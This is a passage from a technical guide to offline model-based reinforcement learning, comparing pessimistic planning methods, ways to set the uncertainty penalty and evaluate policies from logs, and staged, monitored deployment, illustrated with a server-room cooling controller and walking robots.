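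Measurements by Lu and colleagues cast some doubt on that explanation. On HalfCheetah, the same estimate ranked the true errors moderately well, even in rollouts that exploited the model. However, an estimate can rank errors fairly well even if its relationship to them is far from linear. MOPO's own experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because using the true model error as the penalty did not raise its score on the jumping task. A perfect estimate would therefore not have closed the gap with COMBO, whose advantage on that task probably comes from how it treats values.

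COMBO might help with edge-of-reach states for the same reason, since it still lowers value estimates when the model is perfect. But Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail as models improve, because its theory also assumes full-length rollouts. Their results table for the true dynamics covers only penalty methods and RAVL, so the question is open.

### Plan against the worst plausible model

Uehara and Sun's guarantee, described earlier, scores each policy by its lowest return under any model that fits the log well. The difficulty is finding that worst model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the model to be an opponent. After an ordinary fit to the log, RAMBO alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to make the policy do worse. The model minimises

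loss = w · V − average of ln P(s′, r | s, a) over the log

where V is the policy's expected return in the model and w is a small weight. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it is not a penalty strength.) The second term keeps predictions accurate for logged states and actions. It says nothing about a valve opening of 10% if the log has none, so the first term can gradually teach the model that the room overheats there.

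RAMBO computes the change to the model by simulating a step and comparing r + γV(s′), the value of the simulated outcome, with Q(s, a), the value predicted for the step. It then adjusts the model to make outcomes that were better than predicted less likely and worse ones more likely. RAMBO represents the model as an ensemble but does not use the disagreement between the networks.

RAMBO's average score over 12 standard logs was 69, compared with 58 when w was set to zero and the rollout lengths were kept the same. This is the most informative comparison because scores for rival methods depend heavily on who ran them. Rigter and colleagues report an average of 34 for MOPO on these tasks, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists 70, slightly more than RAMBO.

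RAMBO's average score of 69 comes from choosing the best of three settings by real return. When Rigter and colleagues chose the setting offline, using the size and stability of the learned values, the average fell to 65. RAMBO was also weak on logs with much expert behaviour. On the Hopper log that mixes half-trained and expert behaviour, it scored 83, well below a policy that simply copies the logged behaviour. On maze tasks with a four-legged robot, it averaged 11, against 63 for the best model-free method. Rigter and colleagues suggest this may be because model-based policies are too aggressive and run into walls.

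The weight w is hard to set. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, varied it on a HalfCheetah log. Values of 0, 0.0003 (RAMBO's usual setting) and 0.005 gave similar value estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates fell towards extremely negative numbers, and at 0.1 the updates to the model became so large that training collapsed.

Their alternative, ROMI, limits how far the opponent can go. It trains the model to predict a next state about as bad as the worst one within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. If the recorded temperature is 24.0 °C and ξ is 0.3 °C, the target is the lowest value of any temperature between 23.7 and 24.3 °C, which will usually be the value at 24.3 °C. Because ξ is in degrees, it is easier to choose than w. But ROMI applies this rule only to logged transitions, so for a 10% opening that the log lacks,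 its pessimism depends on how the network extrapolates. Qiao and colleagues also reweight the logged examples during training, because a model that only gets the values right may predict states that the system would never reach.

### Use the worst member of the ensemble

A simpler approach is to treat the ensemble itself as the set of plausible models. In Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, the method, RRPI, computes the next state's value under every network and uses the lowest:

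Q(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ E[V(s′) under model i]

In the heated-tank example, five models predicted between 64 and 76 °C at a 90% opening. If hotter is worse, RRPI updates the value as if the tank will reach 76 °C. It also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so that behaviour does not change abruptly when a different model becomes the worst.

Over 18 logs, RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. Using the worst-case model contributed to this result. When Lin, Fu and colleagues used a randomly chosen model instead, the score fell on every log, by 1–32% on 17 of them and by 72% on the other. They describe the method as needing no explicit uncertainty estimate, but it still depends on disagreement between the models, so it doesn't protect against a mistake they all make.

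Comparing values has an advantage over comparing predicted states. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, point out that models may disagree about the next state even when the system would evolve similarly from each predicted state. Suppose five models disagree by 3 °C about the temperature an action will produce in a corner of the server room that contains no servers. A penalty on disagreement would discourage the action, even though the values computed from the five predictions would differ little. Comparing values works only if the reward includes everything the owner cares about.

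Guo and colleagues also criticise strict worst-case planning for relying on a single model. Suppose an action's value under five models is −40, −12, −11, −10 and −9. The worst case is −40, although the other four values are near −10. Their method, PMDB, draws N models at each step and uses the k-th worst value. With N = 5 and k = 2, the value would be −12. Raising N makes the method more pessimistic and raising k makes it less so, while N = k = 1 amounts to ordinary averaging.

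Guo and colleagues report clearly better results than earlier methods on 9 of 18 logs, without tuning for each task. Lin, Fu and colleagues found that PMDB averaged 88.2, 0.9 less than RRPI. Choosing the worst or the k-th worst model makes little difference to those averages, but it could be very important if the one pessimistic model is right.

Another method judges a policy by its worst-case improvement over an existing controller, across models that fit the log well. ARMOR (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this by training a model adversarially and comparing each policy with a chosen reference policy in the same model.

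| Policy | Return in model A | Return in model B | Worst return | Worst change from the operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | −100 | −150 | −150 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | −95 | −140 | −140 | +5 |
| Candidate 2 | −130 | −130 | −130 | −30 |

Candidate 2 has the higher worst-case return, but if model A is right, it is much worse than leaving the operators in charge. Candidate 1 improves on the operators in both models. Keeping the operators' policy always gives a change of zero, so a planner that finds the best worst-case change never chooses a policy that does worse than the operators in any of its models. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds regardless of the log's coverage and for any admissible setting of the method. It is attractive to an owner who already has a working controller, but it requires one of the models to match the real room.

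### Average over plausible models

A *Bayesian* planner gives each plausible model a probability and maximises the average return across them, weighted by those probabilities. It weighs uncertainty instead of avoiding it. In the earlier example of two server rooms with the same log, a 10% opening gained 1 in room A and lost 8 in room B. If the planner gives each room a probability of 50%, the expected change is −3.5 and it stays with the familiar setting. If it gives room A 95%, the expected change is +0.55 and it tries 10%. These probabilities cannot come from the log, which is identical for both rooms. In practice, they come from the ensemble.

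*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, from December 2025, argues for this approach with a method called NEUBAY. Its policy has a memory, so it can work out during use which of the models fits the system and adapt. In an example with two slot machines, the log contains only plays of the first, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, a planner always plays the first machine. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the second and stays with it if it pays better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, staying with the first for 100 plays means missing about 40 payouts, whereas if it pays out 10% of the time, trying it five times means missing about two.

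This is also the main drawback for a user concerned with safety, because the policy does its trial and error while in use. In the server room, it could be acceptable for the policy to try a 15% opening for five minutes to see how the temperature responds, but it would not be acceptable to try an unfamiliar drug dose on a patient. The paper suggests bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

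NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long rollouts to stop values from exploding. A rollout of H steps adds up H simulated rewards and then adds a learned value, discounted by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, an error in that value keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. Longer rollouts therefore weaken the edge-of-reach mechanism, but they make the result depend more on the model staying accurate over many steps.

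Three design choices make long rollouts possible in NEUBAY. It has 100 networks but uses the same one throughout a rollout. Each network rescales its internal signals at every step (*layer normalisation*), which limits how far a single prediction can move the state. A rollout stops when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. NEUBAY then uses the learned value for the rest of the return, whereas MOReL penalises the policy at that point.

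On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran longer than 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The stopping rule was decisive. The table gives averages over 12 standard logs, with one setting changed at a time.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY: 100 networks, no penalty, stop above the log's highest disagreement | 80.1 |
| Stop above the 99th percentile of disagreement in the log | 45.1 |
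| Stop above the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Small penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 |

Stopping rollouts earlier made the policies much worse, because shorter rollouts rely more on learned values, which became far too high. NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty by default, but it still needs the ensemble to represent the plausible models and to decide when to stop. If all the networks are wrong about a 10% opening but their estimated uncertainty is low, the rollout continues.

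It averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best method that penalises uncertainty or restricts the policy. Across 33 logs from several benchmarks, it had the best mean score on seven. It did well on logs of poor behaviour and on logs with moderately broad coverage, but was among the best on only three of 15 logs with narrow coverage. On one of these, from a half-trained Hopper policy, it scored 54, and adding a penalty raised the score to 106. As with MOPO, the researchers tuned the settings for each log using returns from the real environment.

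*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids penalizing uncertainty. Its method, PSPO, draws models from an ensemble with unequal probabilities and updates those probabilities during training. A model gets a higher probability if the rewards and next states it predicts agree with the current value estimates. If three models have squared disagreements with those estimates of 0.5, 1 and 3, and the method's sensitivity setting is 1, their probabilities are about 59%, 36% and 5%. PSPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update.

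Lin, Zhang and colleagues prove that this process converges under certain conditions, and report better results than existing methods in both deterministic and noisy systems. However, the weights measure agreement with values that the program itself has learned, so if those values are too high, the models that support the overestimate can gain weight. The limit on policy changes slows the resulting drift but does not reveal it.

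### Match the method to the symptom

Exploding values are the easiest problem to detect, because the designer can find them without running the policy on the real system. If rewards in the server room lie between −10 and 0 and γ is 0.99, every true value lies between −1,000 and 0, so a learned value of +500 must be wrong. If the rewards in the rollouts look normal, the fault is probably in how the program learns values, and RAVL's minimum or longer rollouts are suitable remedies. A cap on the values, which RRPI uses, also limits the damage. Raising the penalty on model uncertainty may bring the values down too, but the problem can return when the model improves. Values far below −1,000 suggest the opposite fault, such as too large a weight w in RAMBO.

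A policy with a high simulated return and a low real one has usually exploited the model, unless the system has changed. The gap appears only when the policy runs on the real system, so the first supervised period should record every state and action. The designer can then feed those records to the ensemble and look at the steps where the predictions failed. If the networks disagreed there, planning with the worst or k-th worst network would have made the policy more cautious. If they agreed, RRPI, PMDB and NEUBAY would probably have made the same mistake. COMBO is more likely to avoid it, because it lowers the value of actions that are rare in the log even when the networks agree. RAMBO may also help, since it can make predictions more pessimistic wherever the log does not constrain them.

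The third symptom is a policy that does almost exactly what the operators did. If the models disagree only about things that hardly affect the return, a method that compares values will give the policy more freedom than a penalty on predicted states. PMDB with a larger k allows more freedom still, and averaging over models allows the most, if the owner can tolerate some experiments in service. But staying close to the log may be justified. If the operators kept the valve at 40% nearly all year, the log contains little data on other settings, and NEUBAY's results on narrow logs suggest that removing the pessimism will not make up for the missing data. In that case, running the valve at 35% for a few supervised days would be more useful than trying another algorithm.

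## Set the strength of the penalty and evaluate the policy offline

The designer has to choose λ before the planner can subtract λu from the reward. The log does not contain the right value, so researchers have usually found it by trying several values on the real system or on the simulator that stands in for it. To avoid such trials, the designer has to estimate from the log how well each candidate policy would do.

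### Why theory does not supply λ

The λ in MOPO's proof, 99 in the earlier example, is valid only if u never understates the model's error. Yu and colleagues advise raising λ if u is too small and lowering it if u is too large, but a designer cannot measure the model's error along the path of a policy that has never run. For most of their benchmark logs, they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, each with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination that scored best.

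Lu and colleagues searched more widely, and their best values of λ for 12 logs ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. Some of that range comes from different formulas for u. But on Hopper, with the ensemble standard deviation as u and nearly the same rollout lengths and numbers of networks, the best λ was 4.46 for the log of a random policy and 37.28 for the log of a half-trained one. A value that suits one log can therefore be eight times too small for another log from the same robot.

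They also tried adjusting λ automatically during training to meet a fixed target, with the same target for every log. This removes the need to pick λ for each log, but someone still has to pick the target.

A designer can calculate a starting value for λ. In the earlier example, the Wasserstein version of MOPO's theorem gave a λ of about 5 per degree of model error. If tests on held-out days show that the ensemble's spread must be multiplied by 4 to cover most one-step errors, λ becomes about 20 per degree of spread. The 5 depends on a guess about how steeply the return changes with temperature, and the 4 holds only for the operators' behaviour, so a sensible search might cover values from 5 to 80.

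### A robot at three penalty strengths

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies from fixed logs and ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They know of no earlier case in which a policy trained offline with an uncertainty penalty performed full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

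Singh later tested the calibration of their dynamics model, RWM-U. Its shared network takes in the last 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, of observations and actions. During training, the model predicts eight steps ahead from its own predictions, and the loss averages the errors over all eight.

In each training round, the program starts 4,096 simulated robots from logged observations and runs each for 100 steps, or two seconds. At each step, the uncertainty u is the variance of the five ensemble members' mean predictions. The policy learns from the reward r − λu through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Over 2,500 rounds, training uses about a billion simulated steps, from a log of six million. The policy therefore has many chances to find even a rare flaw in the model and learn to exploit it.

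With λ = 0.2, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but the real robot had an unstable gait and collided frequently. With λ = 2.0, it stood still or made small, ineffective movements. With λ = 1.0, it walked stably. In a wider comparison, values of 0.5 or less were too small and values of 2.0 or more were too large, so the usable range spanned at most a factor of four.

Someone who reuses λ = 1.0 should check the formula for u. The paper defines u as the variance of the five means, while Singh describes the released model's penalty as their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the penalty at λ = 1.0 is 0.01 using the variance and 0.1 using the standard deviation.

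### Choosing λ without the collisions

Li, Krause and Hutter judged the values of λ by how the policies performed on the real dynamics. They could probably have learned some of this offline. An excessive penalty keeps the policy where the model is accurate, so a policy that hardly moves on the real robot will probably hardly move in the model either. A designer can command a walking speed in the model, see that the policy does not reach it, and reject that λ. In the server room, the equivalent policy copies the operators' valve openings and saves nothing.

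A λ that is too small is harder to detect, because the simulated reward looks excellent. The uncertainty u along the rollouts is a better warning sign. The designer can replay logged actions in the model for 100 steps from held-out states and record the 99th percentile of u at each step. A candidate policy whose rollouts exceed that level much more than 1% of the time is leaving the region the log covers. The smallest λ that prevents this is a reasonable choice if the policy still does its task.

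This rule compares u only with other values of u, so it works even if the spread is too small by the same factor everywhere. It fails if the networks all make the same wrong prediction. Nobody has tested whether it would have selected 1.0 for ANYmal.

A physics simulator would be a stronger check, because its errors do not come from the log. Li, Krause and Hutter had a simulator, where a fall does no damage, but the owner of a server room may have to build one.

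### When more real data made the policy worse

The same study varied the share of real data in the log while keeping the total at one million transitions. The simulated data came from many stages of training a policy under heavily randomised conditions. The real data came from running that policy on ANYmal. The normalised scores are for walking on the real robot.

| Policy | Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
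|---|---|---|---|
| Trained offline | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Trained offline | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| Trained offline | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| Trained offline | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | – | – | 0.79 |
| Trained online in a carefully tuned simulator | – | – | 0.88 |

With 20% real data, the offline policy beat both the policy that had collected the data and the one trained online in simulation. With 60%, it did much worse than the collecting policy, and failures became more common. Li, Krause and Hutter explain that the real trajectories lacked failures and other risky behaviour from which the model could learn what to avoid. The way they collected the real data supports this. The robot followed random speed commands inside a rectangular safety boundary, and the program replaced any command that would have taken it outside.

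The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the mixtures with more real data also had less simulated data. The paper's appendix describes collecting only 200,000 real transitions, about an hour of walking, so it is unclear where the 400,000 and 600,000 real transitions in the last two mixtures came from. If they repeat the same hour, the model had even less variety to learn from than it would have had with that many distinct transitions.

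For the server room, the result supports adding simulated overheating to a log from careful operators, if a trustworthy simulator exists. It also supports choosing λ again whenever the log changes.

### Reweight the logged runs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from a log made by a different policy. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the logged runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If π is the new policy and b the behaviour policy, the weight of a run is

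w = [π(a₀ | s₀) / b(a₀ | s₀)] · [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] · …

and the estimated return is the average of w · G over all logged runs, where G is the return of each run. This needs no dynamics model. It is correct on average if b is known, b sometimes takes every action that π might take, and the recorded state includes everything the operators reacted to. For human operators, the designer has to estimate b.

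Suppose operators choose a low or a high valve opening with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the low one 90% of the time. Each low opening multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each high opening multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A log of 1,024 runs with ten decisions each would typically look like this.

| Low openings in the run | Number of runs | Weight of each run | Share of total weight |
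|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 10 | 39.7 | 39% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 | 120 | 0.49 | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | 848 | Under 0.06 | 1% |

The usual measure of how much data remains is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is about 7, so 1,024 runs give about as much information as seven runs of the new policy. Ten decisions cover only 50 minutes, and for a full day of 288 decisions the designer would need more than 10⁶¹ runs to get an effective sample size of one.

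The estimate can also be badly wrong without looking unusual. There is a 37% chance that a log of this size contains no run with ten low openings. In that case, if every run has a return of −100, the estimate is typically about −65, because a third of the weight is missing. Sparse data can therefore make a policy look better than it is in a system with negative rewards. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs removes this error but does not increase the effective number of runs.

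*Doubly robust* estimators reduce the problem by starting from a learned value estimate and using the weights only to correct it. DualDICE avoids the long product by estimating how much more often each state and action occurs under the new policy than in the log. Neither method can supply outcomes for a valve opening that never appears in the log.

### Fit the policy's values

*Fitted Q evaluation* learns the action values of a fixed policy from single transitions. In each round, the program fits a new estimate to the target

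Q_new(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q_old(s′, a′)

for every logged transition, where a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. It repeats this until the values settle, then averages Q over the starting states and the policy's first actions.

Unlike the action-value methods used to find a policy, this procedure takes no maximum over actions, so it does not select for overestimates. But a′ may still be missing from the log. If the policy would open the valve to 10% in the next state, and the network estimates a value of −20 when the true value is −80, the target is 59.4 too high and no logged reward corrects the error. The result also depends on the network size, the number of rounds and other settings, and the designer has to choose these without knowing the right answer.

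A shortcut is to rank policies by the values they learned during training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, uses the average value in the final round. This requires no extra work, but it would favour a policy whose learned values had grown far too large.

### Simulate in a separate model

The third approach is to run the finished policy in a dynamics model that the planner did not use. The designer trains this model on days that were not used to train the planner's ensemble, preferably with a different architecture or some known physics. The designer then runs the policy from held-out starting states to the end of the period that matters and averages the returns, leaving out the penalty.

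Evaluating the policy with a separate model avoids repeating the chance errors that made the policy look good, but not the errors both models share. Large disagreement between the models is therefore a good reason to reject the policy, while agreement is much weaker evidence in its favour.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse the training ensemble but also check its calibration. Their method, SOReL, first tunes the models until the squared error of their average prediction on logged data is small and roughly equal to the variance between them. It then trains a policy across all the models and takes the median simulated return as its forecast. If the error is much larger than the variance, the ensemble is overconfident and the designer should not trust the forecast.

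On logs collected for the study to have broad coverage, SOReL's forecasts missed the real return by an average of 120 for HalfCheetah and 70 for Hopper, while fitted Q evaluation missed by 470 and 550. The HalfCheetah figures include only the log sizes that passed the check. SOReL also tended to underestimate the return, which is safer than overestimating it.

Like any test on logged data, the calibration check does not cover valve openings missing from the log. In a noisy system such as the server room, the designer would also have to subtract the noise before using the check. The method divides the squared error by twice the noise variance, so even a perfect model would appear to have an error of 0.5 if the designer compared its predictions with individual temperatures.

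### How well offline scores choose settings

Choosing λ requires only an evaluation method that ranks the candidates correctly. Fellows and colleagues tested this with TOReL, which applies SOReL's forecasts to policies from other methods, including MOPO and MOReL. The forecasts had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks.

In a comparison on ten tasks, TOReL met that standard on six, fitted Q evaluation on four, importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator on one each, and DualDICE on none. The older methods had one advantage, because they used settings that earlier researchers had tuned in the real environment. The comparison took about 2,000 training runs, which was too many to repeat, so small differences in the results may be due to chance.

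These results support using offline scores to discard poor candidates. They do not support trusting the order of two candidates with similar scores.

### Hidden tuning on the real system

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training one policy offline and deploying it directly from training several and running them all to find the best. Much of the undocumented tuning mentioned earlier does the second, often with no limit on the number of trial runs.

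The search by Yu and colleagues, for example, covered four combinations of settings with three training runs each, or 12 policies per log. Testing them in simulation takes only computing time, but testing each for a week in the server room would take 12 weeks, and some of the policies would have a λ far too small.

Tuning also accounts for much of the reported performance. With one setting for all 12 logs, Lu and colleagues reached an average score of 49.0. Choosing the better of two settings raised it to 57.8, and a full search for each log raised it to 65.2. Fellows and colleagues found that a tuning program that ran policies in the real environment needed between 5,000 and 36,000 steps on four tasks to match the settings that TOReL had chosen offline. At one step every five minutes, that would take between 17 and 125 days.

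To show how many trials tuning takes, Jackson and colleagues gave each method a fixed range of settings and a budget of one-episode trials. They trained 20 policies per method and log, then repeatedly drew eight and had a program divide the trials among them and pick one. Outside robot locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth of ten methods and never beat behaviour cloning, whatever the budget. The original papers tested these three methods almost entirely on locomotion, so their published settings may be a poor guide for a cooling plant.

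A few trials can even make the choice worse. The researchers found "distractor" policies, which had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose one controller saves 10% of energy every day, while another saves 14% on four days out of five and overheats the room on the fifth. After a one-day trial of each, the second looks better 80% of the time. With more candidates, at least one distractor is more likely to have a lucky first trial.

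This kind of tuning weakens a claim of offline safety because the claim depends on avoiding trial and error. Even if each policy learned entirely from the log, the choice among them came from trials on the system, including trials of the rejected policies. Li, Krause and Hutter report their failures at λ = 0.2, so readers can take them into account. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a fixed budget of real interactions between comparing policies and improving them. This approach is legitimate, but its trials need the same supervision as any other live exploration.

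### A defensible way to choose

The log records the actual return of one policy, the operators' own, so the designer can test the evaluation methods against it before using them. A harder test is to estimate the night shift's return from the day shift's records and compare the estimate with the return the night shift earned in similar weather and under similar load. A method that fails either test should not be used to choose the controller.

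1. Divide the log by whole days into one part for planning, one for evaluation and one for a final check.
2. Before training, write down the candidate values of λ, the rollout lengths, the number of training runs per setting and the rule for choosing. Include the operators' policy as a candidate.
3. Train all the policies. Reject any whose learned values are impossible, whose rollouts are more uncertain than replays of logged actions, or which break the temperature limit in any model.
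4. Score the remaining policies in the separate model and with fitted Q evaluation. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is adequate, for example at least 30.
5. For each λ, take the worst result among its training runs, so that one lucky run does not decide the matter. Compare it with the operators' score from the same method.
6. Choose the λ with the best such result. If several are close, take the largest λ. If none clearly beats the operators, keep the existing controller.
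7. Score the chosen policy once on the final days. If the result is much worse than before, do not go back and choose another policy using those days.

The thresholds are judgments, and the procedure cannot detect an error that all the models share. But someone else can check every decision if the designer keeps the following record.

| Record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Version of the log and the days in each part | Whether evaluation data leaked into training |
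| λ, the formula for u and the units of every variable | What the penalty actually subtracts |
| Every policy trained, including the rejected ones | How many candidates the winner had to beat |
| Each method's estimate for the new policy and for the operators | Whether the predicted gain exceeds the method's known error |
| Effective sample size, and the share of actions outside the log's coverage | How much of the estimate rests on data |
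| Every run on the real system, with its length and any failures | Whether the choice was really offline |
| Where any borrowed settings came from | Whether someone else tuned them on a similar live system |
| The predicted energy use and temperature range for the first week | Whether the first supervised period confirms the forecast |

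## Put the policy into service

The policy's first week on the real valve is an experiment that tests the forecast the designer recorded when choosing the policy. The plan for that week should therefore state what the policy may do, what staff will measure and which results will end the trial.

### Give the policy control in stages

For the server room, a sensible order is the following.

1. *Shadow mode.* For two weeks, the policy only proposes valve openings. The designer looks for proposals outside the log's coverage and for live readings that differ from logged ones.
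2. *Approval.* An operator accepts or rejects each proposal and notes the reason for every rejection. The reasons often reveal something missing from the state or the reward.
3. *Limited range.* The policy moves the valve itself, but only between 35% and 50%, where the log has most entries, and only while staff are present.
4. *Wider range.* The designer relaxes one limit at a time, first the hours and then the range, and checks the results before relaxing the next.

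The approval stage has to be short, because nobody can judge 288 proposals a day carefully for long. In 2016, Google's data-centre operators began carrying out a program's cooling recommendations by hand, but they found that this took too much effort (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Google then let the program control the cooling directly, within deliberately narrow limits.

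A stage without incidents proves little, because thirty days without overheating are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an incident every ten or eleven days on average. The limits and the fallback controller have to protect against rarer faults.

Measuring the saving also takes planning, because weather and server load change from month to month. The designer can choose each day's controller by tossing a coin that morning. If daily energy use varies with a standard deviation of 8%, ten days with each controller are enough to detect a 10% saving fairly reliably. Detecting a 3% saving would take about 110 days with each.

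The stopping rules should contain numbers. For example, the policy goes back one stage if more than 10% of a week's temperatures fall outside the model's 95% margins, and the trial ends if the air passes 27 °C and nobody can explain why. People should agree on the rules before the trial starts, because after months of work they will be tempted to explain away a warm afternoon.

### Watch the predictions while the policy runs

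The dynamics model remains useful after training because it predicts the effect of each action. Before the valve moves, a monitor can check how much the ensemble's predictions differ for the proposed opening. Five minutes later, it can compare the predicted temperature with the observed one. If the spread in predictions or the temperature error crosses its threshold, the old controller takes over.

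The two checks catch different faults. If the models disagree about a 10% opening, the monitor can block it in advance. If they all predict 24 °C and the room reaches 26 °C, only the second check reveals the mistake, after the room has warmed. The second check also catches faults unrelated to the policy, such as a jammed valve. It is enough by itself only where the system can survive one bad step, so it is not enough for most drug doses.

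Raising any of the thresholds reduces false alarms but causes more faults to be missed. Suppose the prediction errors in normal operation are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. A valve then starts to stick, which makes every reading 0.6 °C warmer than predicted.

| Alarm when the error exceeds | False alarms | Average time to notice the sticking valve |
|---|---|---|
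| 0.6 °C | 13 a day | 10 minutes |
| 0.9 °C | 5 a week | 32 minutes |
| 1.2 °C | 1 every 55 days | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.6 °C twice running, in the same direction | 2 a week | 30 minutes |

The last rule is better than the 0.9 °C rule on both counts, because a fault persists while noise usually does not. Real errors are often correlated from one reading to the next, so the designer should count false alarms on held-out days instead of relying on the normal distribution.

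Even two false alarms a week add up to about 100 a year. If the valve sticks three times a year, only about 3% of alarms are real, and staff who investigate each one will soon stop taking them seriously. But switching back automatically to the old controller for an hour uses only a little extra energy. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for the automatic switch than for calling an engineer.

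The old controller also has to take over early enough to keep the temperature within the limit. If the room can warm by 0.5 °C per step and a fully open valve takes three steps to have any effect, the handover must happen at least 1.5 °C below the limit.

Some monitors need no dynamics model. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes monitors that detect failures without training on examples of them. One compares the overlapping parts of a robot's successive plans, because erratic changes of plan often precede a failure. Another uses a vision-language model, which interprets camera images, to check whether the task is progressing. In the server room, a similar warning sign would be a planner that at 14:00 plans a 40% opening for 14:30, then at 14:05 changes it to 80% although the load has not changed. Comparing successive plans can work even when all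 the models in an ensemble share a mistake.

### Filter actions by where they lead

A one-step check can come too late. A robot pulling a block out of a tower may reach a point where the tower still stands but no action can save it. A *safety filter* looks further ahead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe from a fixed log of robot behaviour. Leaving out a discount factor, it learns a safety value

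V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where ℓ(s) is negative in a failure and positive elsewhere. A negative V means that failure will follow whatever the robot does.

UNISafe also makes ℓ negative wherever the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds a threshold ε, so it treats unfamiliar situations as failures. During operation, it simulates the proposed action for one step. If the predicted state's safety value is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the action that leads to the highest safety value.

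Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, then raised and lowered it by 0.3 to see how much it mattered. They tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid a region no logged trajectory had entered.

| Threshold | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% |

Raising the filter's threshold did far more harm than lowering it. An engineer who raises it because the filter interrupts too often could remove most of the protection with one small change.

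In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with an uncertainty estimate that includes noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

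The last filter had the fewest failures, partly because the robot often did not finish its task. UNISafe's own estimate is meant to separate lack of data from noise. UNISafe cut failures almost as much and let the robot complete more tasks. On a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a block tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures.

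One failure in five attempts is still too many for most uses. Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers only recognizing familiar transitions, not the safety of the whole system. It also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing outside disturbs it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, from 2026, sets its threshold in a similar way and has the same gap for unfamiliar states. A filter can also fail when the ensemble makes a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty, so the server room would still need its separate temperature rule.

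### Cooling plants

Cooling has the most detailed record of learned control in service, although *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

Google's 2018 system used neural networks to predict energy use and temperature, and it discarded actions with low confidence estimates. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked them again. If the system broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below nine months later. Because they compare with past performance, changes in equipment or load may explain part of the gain.

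*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may have been a predictive one. It counts the trials with Trane, whose controller trained offline, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper considers a 17.9% cost reduction from model-predictive control at Google rigorously documented.

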